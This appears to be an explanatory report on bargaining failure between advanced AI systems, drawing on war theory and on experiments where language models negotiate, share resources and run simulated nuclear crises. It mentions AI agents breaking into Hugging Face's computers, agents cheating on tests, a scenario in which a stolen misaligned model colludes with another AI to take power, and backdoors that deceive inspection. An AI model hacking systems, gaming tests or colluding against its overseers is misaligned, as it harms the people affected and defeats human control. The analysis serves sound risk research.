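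The break-in is stronger evidence of misalignment the less likely it would have been if future systems were going to be safe. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that present training methods will produce power-seeking systems. If the break-in was three times as likely if they will as if they won't, that estimate should rise to 25%. If it was only 1.2 times as likely, because agents would cheat on tests either way, the estimate should rise to about 12%.

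The AI Impacts answers date from long before the incident. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within ten years above 10%. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, called 10% "not an unreasonable estimate" in International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, but added that "nobody knows how to estimate it". *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes Christiano as now seeing a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Of these warnings, Christiano's is the closest to misalignment, but it doesn't include a probability.

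Others reject such estimates. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objects in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that a scientific claim has to be open to disproof. The newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* later asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts how likely extinction, or a comparable loss of control over the future, is before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors answered 60–80%, others gave low figures, and a third group thought nobody knows enough to give a figure.

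*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked language models AI Impacts' question. The models may well have learned from text about the earlier surveys, so their agreement with the researchers' median adds little independent evidence.

### One powerful system or several

None of this determines how many powerful systems there will be. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein call that question the polarity problem. In their simplest model, the first advanced system prepares an attack that would permanently disempower its rival, and the rival prepares a defence as soon as it is able to. The outcome is "unipolar", with one system left in charge, if

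attack time < lag time + defence time

Lag time is how far behind the rival is. Development time drops out of the calculation because the model assumes it is the same for both systems.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give an example in which an attack takes about 6 days, a defence takes 3, and the rival is 60 days behind, if we take their unit of time to be a day. The leader wins easily. In another example, an attack takes 30 days, a defence takes 3, and the rival is 15 days behind, so the rival is ready with 12 days to spare. When they allow for uncertainty about each length of time, the chance of a unipolar outcome in the second example is still only about 0.3%.

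Someone who cannot estimate the three times can rank them by length instead, because the leader wins if either the lag or the defence takes longer than the attack. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein imagine a person who is fairly confident that the lag will be months while attacks and defences take days. That person's probabilities imply at least a 92% chance of a unipolar outcome. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think both conditions are fairly likely, so a single winner is the more likely outcome in their simplest model.

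**Speed of progress.** Faster progress can turn a small lead into a decisive one. Suppose the leader's attack takes 60 days, the rival's defence takes 10, and the rival is 30 days behind. The rival survives because its defence is ready on day 40. If more capable systems did everything ten times faster but the rival was still 30 days behind, the attack would take 6 days and the defence would not be ready until day 31, so the leader would win.

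**Gaps between developers.** More developers usually means smaller gaps, while sudden jumps in capability make them larger. In one published scenario, set in 2027, the leading American company is a month ahead of two rivals and over six months ahead of a Chinese company. Chinese hackers steal the leader's best model, which is misaligned and lets them take it. The model and the Chinese company's own AI then combine in something like a corporate merger, so that neither can betray the other. The scenario illustrates that theft can close a gap overnight and that a deal, as well as a war, can reduce the number of competitors, but it is not evidence of how likely these events are.

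**Open models.** When a developer publishes a model that anyone can download and run, everyone has access to the same software for that model, and only differences in computing power remain. This helps keep the world multipolar if the published models are nearly as good as the best ones, but they may not be. In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), 17 of 25 researchers expected companies or governments to increasingly keep systems with advanced coding or research skills for internal use.

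**Attack and defence.** In computer security, an attacker needs only one weakness that the defender has missed. If each side has time to find only one weakness, they will probably find different ones and the attack will succeed. A defender with enough resources can find and repair nearly all the weaknesses, so the advantage may shift to defence as both sides invest more. The break-in at Hugging Face does not show which side will have the advantage, because an attack in this model has to disempower its target permanently.

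A leader that can win may still choose not to attack. Let V be the value it puts on winning, F on a failed attack, and N on leaving the rival alone. If N is greater than F, attacking is worthwhile only if the chance of success is greater than

(N − F)/(V − F)

With V at 1 and F at 0, a system that values peace at 0.9 needs a better than 90% chance of success to justify attacking. If failure is no worse than peace, any chance of success is enough. More rivals make an attack less attractive, because the leader has to beat all of them. With five rivals and an independent 80% chance against each, it would succeed about a third of the time. A system that does not know whether it is ahead also has more reason to defend itself.

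Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect most leaders to attack unless failure would do them serious harm. They expect this because they assume that the systems seek power, so Thorstad's objection applies here too. An aligned system whose principal does not want to conquer anyone would leave its rivals in power, which could make n_A higher than n_M. A principal who wants conquest would have the opposite effect.

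m also depends on the number of systems. If each has an independent 10% chance of being misaligned, m is 10% with one system and 65% with ten. That sounds worse for humanity, but u rises as well, because nine of the ten would on average be aligned. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively judge that many systems, a tenth of them aligned, would be safer than one system with a 10% chance of alignment, provided that persistent conflict is rare. So m, u and n all have to describe the same set of futures.

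Some futures are multipolar only for a while. If two systems fight a war that both would have made concessions to avoid, the war is a bargaining failure even though only one system survives it. Such a future should count towards n.

### A single winner and the rest of the universe

A system that already dominates the Earth has no equal there to fight and nobody who can seriously threaten it, which removes most bargaining risk on Earth. But it has no control over what other civilisations, if there are any, have built. If it or its successors ever meet a system of comparable power, the two could bind themselves to incompatible demands, as A and B did over the territory.

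Nobody knows whether such civilisations exist, so this possibility is best kept separate from n. If n_A is 30% and aligned systems of comparable power fail to agree 10% of the time, bargaining fails in 3% of aligned futures. If a lone aligned system also has a 20% chance of one day meeting an equal from elsewhere, and the same 10% chance of failing to agree with it, the total rises to 4.4%. For someone sure that Earth will have only one system, these distant encounters would make up nearly all of the remaining risk.

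## Estimating how often capable systems would fail to agree

Having several systems of comparable power is dangerous only if they fail to agree. In the model, f is the chance that they fail. Nobody can measure f yet, because no systems of this kind exist. Estimates must rest on theories of why capable parties fight, and on guesses about how well AI systems would avoid the causes of fighting. Most of the theory comes from the study of war.

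### The puzzle of costly fights

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon started from the fact that wars are costly, so both sides would do better to agree beforehand on the terms the war would have produced. Many familiar explanations account only for why a government might want a war, for instance because no world authority would punish it or because it expects to gain more than it loses. Fearon asked what stops two such governments from finding a deal they both prefer.

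Let the disputed territory be worth 1. If A and B fight, A wins everything with probability p, and the fight costs the two sides c_A and c_B. Fighting is then worth p − c_A to A and 1 − p − c_B to B. Every split that gives A a share between

p − c_A and p + c_B

is better for both than fighting. With even odds and costs of 0.1 each, that means any share for A between 40% and 60%. The width of this range is c_A + c_B, which is exactly what the fight would waste.

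Losses from conflict are measured relative to what is at stake. For two governments with little to gain from each other, even a war that did little damage would be a large loss in this sense. An AI system bargaining over most of the future's resources might regard the loss of some data centres as trivial, which would narrow its range of acceptable deals.

c_A also includes only what A cares about. If humans suffer most of the damage and A is indifferent to them, a ruinous war may be cheap by A's standards. Fearon set aside the human version of this problem, in which leaders enjoy the gains of a war while soldiers and citizens pay for it, though he thought it very important in practice.

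### Secrets about strength and resolve

Suppose the odds are even, A's cost is 0.1, and A can make one take-it-or-leave-it demand. B's cost is either 0.1 or 0.4, and only B knows which. A "tough" B, whose cost is 0.1, will concede up to 60% of the territory, while a "weak" B, whose cost is 0.4, will concede up to 90%.

If A demands 60%, B accepts either way. If A demands 90%, a weak B accepts and a tough B fights, which is worth 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 to A. If A thinks B is tough with probability q, the larger demand is worth

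0.9(1 − q) + 0.4q = 0.9 − 0.5q

This is more than 0.6 whenever q is below 0.6. A then demands 90%, and a fight follows with probability q. When q is 0.5, A expects 0.65 instead of 0.6, so demanding 90% is not a mistake, even though half of all such bargains end in a fight.

Fights become more common as q rises towards 0.6, where they stop because A switches to the safe demand. The switching point depends on how uncertain A is about B's cost, relative to the costs of fighting. Halving all the costs would leave the switching point at 0.6 but halve the waste from each fight. If A could narrow B's cost to either 0.1 or 0.15, it would gamble only when q was below 0.2.

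B could announce that it is tough, but a weak B would make the same announcement, so A learns nothing from it. Fearon gives an example from 21 July 1914, when the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate threats or military measures against Serbia. German leaders gave this little weight because they knew that Russia had reason to say it whether or not it was true. Their foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Mobilising an army is more convincing, since a state that is unwilling to fight may not dare to do it. But this signal works because it raises the risk of war.

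The parties may also disagree about who would win. Fearon imagines two players who can divide $100 between them or each pay $20 to fight for all of it. At even odds, each expects $30 from a fight, so both prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30. If each is certain of winning, each expects $80 from a fight, and no split of the $100 can give both that much.

Before Russia and Japan went to war in 1904, Russian leaders were almost sure they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put his own side's chances at fifty-fifty. Japan had a far better intelligence service and knew how much its army had improved. Sharing such knowledge might have made the Russians more willing to compromise, but states rarely reveal their war plans because an enemy who knows them can fight better.

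Hidden information does not explain every war. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) points out that after a few years of fighting, both sides usually know each other's strength and resolve quite well. Yet 70 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years. Britain went to war in 1939 because it was increasingly sure what Hitler wanted and was unwilling to grant it. AI systems that knew each other's strength and intentions perfectly might therefore still fight.

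### Deals that nobody can enforce

One such reason is that a party may be unable to promise not to use power it will have later. Suppose the territory yields a steady income, and a war would permanently destroy a fifth of its value. A would win a war today with probability 0.3, but it is growing stronger and would win with probability 0.7 from tomorrow on.

If B fights today, it can expect 0.7 × 0.8 = 56% of the income from then on. If B waits, it can keep everything today, but from tomorrow it has to leave A at least 0.7 × 0.8 = 56% to stop A from fighting, which leaves B with at most 44%. If B cares enough about the future, it fights today.

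Both would prefer a treaty that gave A 30% for ever to a war today. A would get 30% instead of an expected 24%, and B would get 70% instead of 56%. But tomorrow A could get 56% by fighting, so it would have no reason to keep to the treaty. B knows this, so B can't rely on A's promise even if A makes it sincerely.

Powell shows that, when both sides are patient, the declining side attacks if

shift in the odds × share that survives the war > share that the war destroys

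In the example this is 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32, which is more than 0.2. If A's chances rose by only 0.2, the left side would be 0.16 and B would wait. A war that destroyed half the territory or more would never be worth starting for this reason, because A's chances cannot rise by more than 1. So preventive wars of this kind can be common only if they leave most of the prize intact, at least by the attacker's standards.

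Powell traces two other kinds of war to the same mechanism. In one, striking first gives an advantage, so whoever waits becomes weaker. In the other, the thing in dispute is a source of strength, as the Golan Heights were in 1967, so each concession makes the next demand harder to resist. Conceding computing power would have the same effect between AI systems.

Settling a dispute over something that can't be divided also requires binding promises. The Franco-Prussian War grew out of a quarrel over which prince should have the Spanish throne, and Fearon remarks that it probably occurred to nobody to have the candidates take turns. In any such dispute, the two sides could also draw lots with the same odds a war would give them and avoid the damage of fighting. Mafia families have reportedly allocated building contracts this way. But the loser of a lottery can still fight, so it works only if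 both sides can bind themselves to the result.

### Demands made in the dark

Even parties that have no secrets and can make any promise binding may fail to agree, because each may have to choose its demand before knowing the other's. In the territorial dispute, both sides demanded 60% and ended up with nothing. Suppose each side can commit to demanding either 60% or 40%. Demanding 40% guarantees 40%, while demanding 60% yields 60% only if the other side demands 40%.

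If A thinks B will demand 40% with probability r, demanding 60% is worth 0.6r to A on average, which is more than the 0.4 A would get by demanding 40% when r is above two thirds. If B thinks the same about A, both demand 60% and get nothing.

Two agents can each be wrong about the other without being irrational. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton calls an agent rational if it does what is best given its beliefs. That definition doesn't guarantee that two agents' beliefs about each other will be compatible. Agents with accurate beliefs can also fail to agree. For example, if each side independently makes a bold demand one time in three, and neither can do better by changing how often it does so, both will make the demand and clash in one case out of nine.

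If both expect A to get the larger share, they never fight. The same game between the same rational parties can therefore end in a fight every time, one time in nine, or never, depending on what they expect. Estimating f requires some evidence about those expectations.

### The race to commit first

A party could avoid this gamble by waiting to see what the other demands, but then the other side can commit to 60% and leave the party that waited with 40%. Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *The "Commitment Races" problem* that agents who care only about consequences will therefore want to make commitments as early as possible. He compares this to the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel wins, unless the other driver has just done the same.

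Threats have the same structure. A commits to destroying something B values unless B meets a demand, and B commits to never meeting it. If each commits before learning of the other's commitment, A carries out its threat and gains nothing.

In Kokotajlo's main example, two AI systems think about game theory for a while and then change themselves so that they will resist and heavily punish anyone who bullies them. Years later they meet, discover that they have different ideas of what counts as bullying, and end up in all-out war. One defines bullying as demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution would give, which is the outcome that maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have hoped for.

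These two rules can give quite different divisions. Suppose A can use the whole territory, but B has no use for more than half of it. The Nash solution gives them half each. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives A two thirds and B one third, because each then has two thirds of its best possible result. If A has committed to the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution and B to the Nash solution, their demands add up to 117% of the territory.

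Kokotajlo argues that even a clever system may not foresee the danger of committing early, because the pressure to commit early is also pressure to commit before thinking everything through. The system may therefore bind itself while it is still less wise than it will become. He also argues that AI systems may not avoid costly fights as often as people do today, because people cannot rewrite their own minds to make a commitment permanent. He adds that some AI systems may be harder to retaliate against than people are, and may care less about their reputation.

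These replies show how a race could happen, not that it would be common. Committing early helps only if the other side finds out in time and gives in. A system that expects stubborn opponents has much less reason to race, and systems that understand the danger may all be stubborn. Kokotajlo called his claims "weakly held" and said he was not certain the problem is big. He also wrote that he would not be surprised if solving bargaining turned out even more important than aligning AI systems' values, because so much is at stake.

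### Preferences that leave less room for a deal

Fearon's result assumes that neither side enjoys hurting the other. With even odds and costs of 0.1 each, the parties can normally agree on any share for A between 40% and 60%. If each side also counts the other's losses as gains for itself, the range shrinks:

| Value placed on each 1% the other side loses | Least A will accept | Most B will concede |
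|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 60% |
| As much as 0.5% for itself | 46.7% | 53.3% |
| As much as 1% for itself | 50% | 50% |

A 50/50 split is still acceptable in every row, so mild spite doesn't start a fight on its own, but it does make a small misjudgement or a slightly excessive demand enough to start one. In the bottom row, the two sides have directly opposed interests, so no agreement is better for both than fighting.

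A taste for risk, by contrast, can leave no division of the territory that both sides would accept. Suppose each side values a share x at x squared, so that it prefers a 50% chance of the whole territory to a guaranteed half. If each has an even chance of winning a war and fighting costs each 0.1, each would insist on at least 63% of the territory, and no division can give both that much. Powell points out that they could still draw lots for the whole territory, which both would prefer to fighting for it, but the loser might not keep the bargain.

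Clifton also describes "unforgiving" agents, which would rather punish an opponent indefinitely than accept anything less than their preferred settlement. Two such agents with different preferences behave as if they had made incompatible commitments. He considers the extreme cases, in which an agent loses nothing by fighting, quite unlikely. Milder forms could arise if developers select systems for beating their opponents, because such selection rewards a system equally whether it wins by harming a rival or by performing better.

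Clifton thinks these causes cover almost every way rational agents could reach an outcome that is worse for all of them. The remaining cases are rather contrived, such as an agent refusing to cooperate because it fears that the other side punishes cooperation.

### The case that capable systems would settle

AI systems may have a solution that governments lack for almost every cause of bargaining failure discussed so far. A could let B study a copy of A until B was satisfied that it understood A's strength and commitments. To make a treaty binding, the two could jointly build a successor whose only goal is to carry it out, which some writers call a "value handshake". Neither side would then have the power to break the treaty.

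If B could have proved its hidden costs, there would have been no fight over them. A tough B would show A its low cost so that A would demand a little less than 60%. A would conclude that any B that kept quiet was weak and would demand 90% from it. Both kinds of B would accept. Game theorists call this "unravelling", because the tough party's willingness to disclose its cost reveals that a silent party is weak.

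Unravelling fails when B cannot prove its strength without also revealing something A could exploit, such as the design of a secret weapon. B could then disclose its strength only after A has bound itself not to exploit the design, and to settle the dispute by a lottery that gives each side the same chance of winning as a war would have. The two systems could also let copies of themselves inspect each other in a sealed computer that outputs only the information the bargain requires.

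Conditional promises can also solve problems of trust. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each party does better by cheating whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither cheated. A program could bind A to cooperate if, and only if, B's program would cooperate with it. But A's program might simulate B's, which simulates A's, and so on forever. One solution is to give each program a small chance of cooperating without simulating the other. If that chance is 5% at each step, the chain ends after 20 steps on average.

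Two mathematical results support this optimism. *Sufficient Conditions for Cooperation Between Rational Agents*, by DiGiovanni and Clifton, cites a 2010 theorem by Kalai and colleagues about parties without secrets. If these parties can make conditional commitments and draw lots together, a Pareto-optimal equilibrium always exists. In an equilibrium, neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone. In 2022, DiGiovanni and Clifton extended the theorem to parties with secrets, as long as they can also make their disclosures conditional.

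Agreements might even be made before the powerful systems exist. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* describes a scenario in which the United States and China agree to share at least some of the future's resources while neither knows which of them would otherwise dominate. AI tools then help them bind themselves to the deal and help third parties enforce it. If it held, such a treaty would deal with shifts in power before they happened.

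Dafoe's "super-cooperative AGI hypothesis" is the strongest version of this case. In the interview *Allan Dafoe on why technology is unstoppable*, he says that if the hypothesis is true, people can concentrate on safety and alignment and let AI systems solve the coordination problems. In the model, f would then be close to zero for aligned systems, which would make b_A·d_A close to zero too. Misalignment would therefore probably be the larger problem.

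### Doubts about the optimistic case

Dafoe is not convinced by the hypothesis he named. He points out that people can read one another fairly well because they share a biology and much of their culture, and that one democracy can learn about another by reading its newspapers. AI systems might have much stranger goals, and a negotiating system has little reason to let its opponent look inside it. Even if the opponent did look, a backdoor (a hidden trigger that makes a system behave completely differently) could deceive it. Dafoe's interviewer said that backdoors were extremely hard to find with the methods of the time.

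Dafoe also thinks AI systems might accept all-or-nothing gambles that most people would refuse. This is a weaker reason to expect fights than it sounds, because a system that is merely indifferent to risk still prefers a range of deals to fighting, as in Fearon's basic case. A cautious system would prefer a wider range.

Clifton's doubts are mostly about timing. If two systems are not transparent to each other, each might have to design a more transparent successor before they could make a deal. That takes time and effort, and a system that does it may fall behind a rival that works on weapons instead. Competitive pressure would be greatest early on, when several developers are racing and a small lead may be decisive.

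Systems might also become dangerous before they become good at cooperating. An early system could be capable of starting a destructive conflict but unable to inspect an opponent, design a successor or foresee the consequences of its own commitments. It would be about as likely as a human government to fight over secrets and broken promises. The attack on Hugging Face is weak evidence for this, because hundreds of agents could already break into another company's computers while techniques for looking inside AI systems were still limited, though such a break-in falls far short of waging a war.

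Disclosure may have limits that progress can't remove. How hard a very complex civilisation would fight might depend on so many details that others could find out only by simulating it, which would take vast resources. Even then, it may be impossible to confirm that the civilisation has disclosed itself accurately. This doubt applies mainly to the distant future, and partial disclosure would still be possible and might be good enough for most bargains.

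Clifton points out that progress on these abilities could make fights more common if it improves credibility only slightly. A threat that nobody believes isn't worth making. Once threats are somewhat believable, more parties may make them and more targets may refuse, so more threats would be carried out, and the outcome could be worse than if nobody could commit to anything.

The most serious doubt is whether the parties would reach a peaceful equilibrium, since the theorems prove only that one exists. The game with demands of 60% and 40% has two peaceful equilibria, one in which A gets 60% and one in which B does, and each side prefers its own. Perfect honesty and unbreakable promises do not settle which one they choose. DiGiovanni and Clifton draw this conclusion themselves, writing that such tools help but "aren't sufficient".

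### Bargaining between programs

*A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026) examines this remaining problem in detail. It rules out the first two causes of conflict by assuming that every commitment is fully credible and that there is no private information. Two systems, A and B, each commit to a "program", a procedure that determines what the system will demand and what it will do if the talks fail. A program can react to the other side's program. For example, A's program might demand everything if it can prove that B's would give in, and otherwise insist on at least half and fight if B refuses.

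This looks much safer than committing to a fixed demand. If both systems use A's program, neither can exploit the other and they can split the territory equally. If B has instead committed to demanding 70% whatever happens, A's program detects this but still demands half, and they fight. A's flexibility does not prevent the fight, because B committed without knowing that A would refuse.

The crucial decisions come before the systems have seen each other's final programs. Until then, each can partly commit itself, for instance by handing control to a successor with certain values. Each can also keep thinking, or choose whether to find out what the other has done. System A may have a reason not to find out, since system B gains nothing from an early aggressive commitment that A refuses to learn about. But B may reason the same way, and then both choose their programs without knowing what the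 other has committed to.

The model does not assume that the systems are in equilibrium, or even that they have accurate beliefs about each other. This makes it more realistic than the theorems but less informative, because it allows both peace and war and gives no probability for either. It also leaves out several things that might prevent fights, including developers' choices about how to train the systems and, because there are only two systems, concern about reputation with others.

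A reader of the model objected that clashing commitments might destroy only part of what is at stake. Suppose each side binds itself to take 51% of a territory and to destroy whatever the other takes above 49%, plus another half a percent for every percent by which its own final share falls short of 51%. Each side ends up with 47%, and only 6% is lost. Under the same rule, two demands of 60% would leave each side with 20%. Milder punishments of this kind would lower d even if f stayed the same, but they would also make bold demands less risky, so clashes might become more frequent.

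Fallback rules could also help. Two systems could each adopt a rule to try a second way of bargaining before they fight if their first demands clash. This works only if both adopt such a rule and their fallbacks are compatible, so the original problem recurs in the choice of fallback, though perhaps with less at stake.

### What would justify a high or a low estimate

History doesn't provide a base rate for bargaining failure. Powell cites a count of 78 wars between states from 1816 to 1985, or about one every two years. Calculating a failure rate would also require the number of serious disputes that governments settled, which the count leaves out. Some of the 78 may also have been wars that at least one government wanted on almost any terms, rather than failures to agree.

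Since f covers the whole period in which several systems hold comparable power, it depends on how many serious disputes they have. If they have fifty, each with an independent 1% chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure is about 39%. If each has a 0.1% chance, it is about 5%. The best argument for a very low f is probably that the systems could build a joint successor early on, which would replace most of those fifty bargains with a single one.

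The risk in the early period should be estimated separately. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 50% chance of a serious dispute before the systems can inspect one another and bind themselves, and a 20% chance that such a dispute ends in failure. If the combined risk from all later disputes is 2%, f is about 12%. Even if the later systems never failed to agree, f would still be 10%. Someone who puts f at 1% therefore has to believe that early disputes are rare or easy to settle, not only that mature systems will be wise.

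A low estimate would be reasonable if rival developers learned to verify each other's systems before those systems could do great damage, and if power shifted slowly enough for treaties to keep up. Agreement would also be more likely if the systems shared an idea of what a fair split is, which they might well do if they learned from similar data. Two systems that both regard 50/50 as the natural division will rarely both demand 60%.

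Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* gives reasons for a higher estimate for wars between AI systems and humans. AI capabilities are hard to measure, so the two sides may disagree about who would win. Capabilities may also jump suddenly, which gives the weaker side a reason to attack early or the stronger side a reason to break its word. And the two sides may lack obvious limits to agree on, such as not attacking cities, because AI systems may not have cities.

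The first two reasons also apply to rival AI systems, especially if developers keep their systems secret. The third applies less, since two AI systems may resemble each other more than either resembles a human society. The estimate should also be higher if the systems are trained mainly to beat their rivals, or are committed early to rigid and different notions of fairness.

Whoever chooses a value for f also has to match it with the right loss. In the examples above, a hidden cost led to war only when B's cost was low, and a patient state attacked a rising rival only when the war would destroy less than half of the prize. If most failures are of these two kinds, f could be fairly high while each failure does limited damage, at least as the systems involved value it. The damage from incompatible commitments has no such limit. In the territory game, the parties made bold demands knowing that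 a clash would destroy everything, because each was confident that the other would back down.

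## Checking the estimate against experiments with present AI systems

Until researchers can observe advanced AI systems bargaining, they can study how current language models do it. In recent experiments, models have haggled over prices, shared fish stocks and led fictional nuclear powers. These experiments don't measure f directly, because nothing real is lost when a simulated deal falls through. But they can show which causes of bargaining failure already occur in AI systems, and whether those causes become rarer as models improve.

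### Overfishing and failed votes

Early results suggested that better reasoning would solve much of the problem. In GovSim, a 2024 simulation by Piatti and colleagues, five agents share a resource such as a fishery. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) explains that the stock regrows at a fixed rate and shrinks if the agents take more than the regrowth can replace. A collapse is a bargaining failure, because smaller catches would have left all five agents better off.

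Most groups failed to preserve the resource. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) attributes most of these failures to poor reasoning about long-term consequences. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026) notes that larger commercial models survived more often.

Later experiments have produced more mixed results. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) cites work in which stronger reasoning did not reliably produce cooperation and capable models failed to coordinate even when they would have given up nothing by doing so.

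A successor to GovSim lets the five agents write rules as short computer programs and vote on them. The rules can punish excessive catches, move fish between agents or expel a member. In the hardest version, the fishery cannot feed all five. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) reports that the agents readily drafted rules that would have saved the group by expelling a member, but almost never passed them.

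Poor understanding is an unlikely explanation, since the agents had written the solution themselves. Like the Spanish throne, a place in the group cannot be divided, but before the draw, a lottery over who must leave would be better for all five than a collapse. The agents also voiced ethical concerns throughout, so their votes seem to reflect moral reluctance more than hostility.

### Promises that nobody enforces

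*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the most systematic test of unenforceable deals. Six models played four games in which each player gains by not cooperating. In the paper's version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players who cooperate get 2 points each and two who defect get 1 each. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. The experimenters told every model to maximise its own points, ran each combination of models three times, and collected more than 50,000 decisions.

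They then changed the rules. In some versions the same players met repeatedly, or saw records of a new partner's past behaviour. In others the players could hand their decision to a mediator with a published plan, or sign a contract that moved points between them. The models themselves proposed the mediators and contracts and voted on which to use. The table gives the average payoff as a share of what full cooperation would have added. The last column comes from a simulation in which users gradually switch to whichever models score best.

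| Rules | All six models | After switching to high scorers |
|---|---|---|
| One meeting, no help | 7% | 2% |
| Records of a new partner's past | 23–32% | – |
| Repeated meetings | 59% | 99% |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

Stronger models did worse than weaker ones in the unmodified games but better when a mediator was available. GPT-4o, the oldest of the six, cooperated about half the time in most of the unmodified games, while the newer models almost always defected. With a mediator, GPT-4o obtained 24% of the gains from cooperation, and the four strongest models obtained between 76% and 87%. The newer models could identify when defection benefited them and when it no longer did, so these failures are mostly due to missing enforcement.

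*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) seems to contradict this. In 51,906 trials with 25 models and 38 games, cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma ranged from 1.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. But these models played each other for ten rounds, whereas the defectors in the top row of the table played only one.

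Affonso found that a model's developer was a better predictor of its cooperation than its size or reasoning ability. Over several generations, the cooperation rate of OpenAI's smallest models fell from 50.3% to 1.5%, while that of Google's Flash models rose from 8.3% to 56.8%. A forecast that cooperation will rise with capability fits the Google results but not the OpenAI results.

Cooperation in the first nine rounds was poor evidence of how a model would act in the tenth and last, which bears on Powell's problem of promises that a party will later have the power to break. Google's Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine but never in round ten, when nobody could punish it any more. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in round ten, compared with 10–20% for people in similar experiments.

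### Knowing the other side's limits

Fearon's theory implies that private information should cause bargains to fail and that disclosing it should prevent this. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) tested this with ten models, including some of the newest from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. In one of the games, a seller with a private cost and a buyer with a private value exchange a fixed number of messages and either settle on a price or walk away. Each model bargained with a copy of itself 30 times under each set of conditions.

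Results for several models supported the theory. Two copies of GPT-5.1 failed to agree in 30% of four-message bargains when they knew only that some profitable price existed, and in 7% when both knew the exact cost and value. For xAI's Grok 4.7, the failure rate in six-message bargains fell from 20% to zero.

But the deals became more lopsided. With full information and six messages, Grok 4.7 sellers took 98.7% of the gains when they spoke first and 17.4% when they spoke second. An uneven split isn't a bargaining failure, but it would give a principal a reason to tell its agent to hold out next time.

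Disclosure also prevented some plain mistakes. When Claude Sonnet 5 knew only its own side's figures, it tried to accept a deal worse than no deal in 8.9% of negotiations, but it never did so with full information.

### Demands that price each other out

The same researchers also ran an auction in which disclosure did harm. Three buyers and three sellers each named one price at the same time and could not revise it. The software paired the highest bid with the lowest asking price, the second-highest bid with the second-lowest asking price, and so on. It completed a sale for each pair in which the bid was at least as high as the asking price.

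Suppose a seller's cost is 20 and a buyer's value is 80, so a sale would create a gain of 60. If both know this, the seller may ask for 60 and the buyer may offer 40. Each claims two thirds of the gain, so there is no sale. This has the same structure as the case of the two systems that each demanded 60% of a territory, except that here the failure to agree destroys nothing.

With full information, the sellers played by every model asked for larger markups over their costs than when they knew only how the participants ranked. Markets run by Claude Opus 5.5 had achieved 94.6% of the possible gains from trade, but with full information they achieved only 64.1%. Grok 4.7 did even worse, dropping to 62.1% after starting at 97.4%. The losses were largest in the markets where each sale was worth most. In those markets, nine of the ten models completed fewer trades with full information, and the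 tenth completed the same number.

This is the best experimental support so far for DiGiovanni and Clifton's point that honesty does not determine which division the parties choose. Greater capability didn't help either. The less capable Claude Sonnet 5 lost under two percentage points from disclosure, while Opus 5.5 lost thirty. Full information also hurt models that weren't facing their own copies. When Erdogan and colleagues paired four models from different developers with one another, all six pairings did 5 to 15 points worse.

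The auction allowed no conversation, which probably explains much of the harm. When Grok 4.7 had full information and could exchange six messages, it reached agreement every time. But talking can also let agents engage in brinkmanship. With full information, GPT-5.1 used its last possible offer in 17 of 30 six-message bargains, and it raised its demand in 13 of those 17. With less information, it used its last offer only five times and raised its demand twice.

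An estimate of f needs the rate of clashes, because average demands can make clashes seem rarer than they are. When Affonso had models from different developers each claim a share of a fixed sum, their average claims ranged from 32% to 51%. But agents that claim 30% half the time and 60% the other half average 45%, which is within that range, and two of them will clash in a quarter of their meetings, when both claim 60%.

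*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) uses a game that counts clashes directly. Two players divide up disks on a board without talking, and both are penalized for every disk on which their choices conflict. But the language model played against recorded choices by people, so the experiment tests whether a model shares human ideas of who should get what, not whether two rival AI systems share such ideas with each other.

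### Models that never concede

The most alarming results come from simulated military crises. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues in which every model tested escalated at first, with rare cases of nuclear use. A 2025 follow-up with 12 newer models gave similar results, and better reasoning did not reduce the risk.

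In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers in 21 games, which lasted 329 turns in total. On each turn, both sides simultaneously chose from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. When one side took a nuclear step, the other backed down only a quarter of the time. Models deliberately chose all-out nuclear war only once, but a rule that simulated accidents escalated two other attacks to all-out nuclear war.

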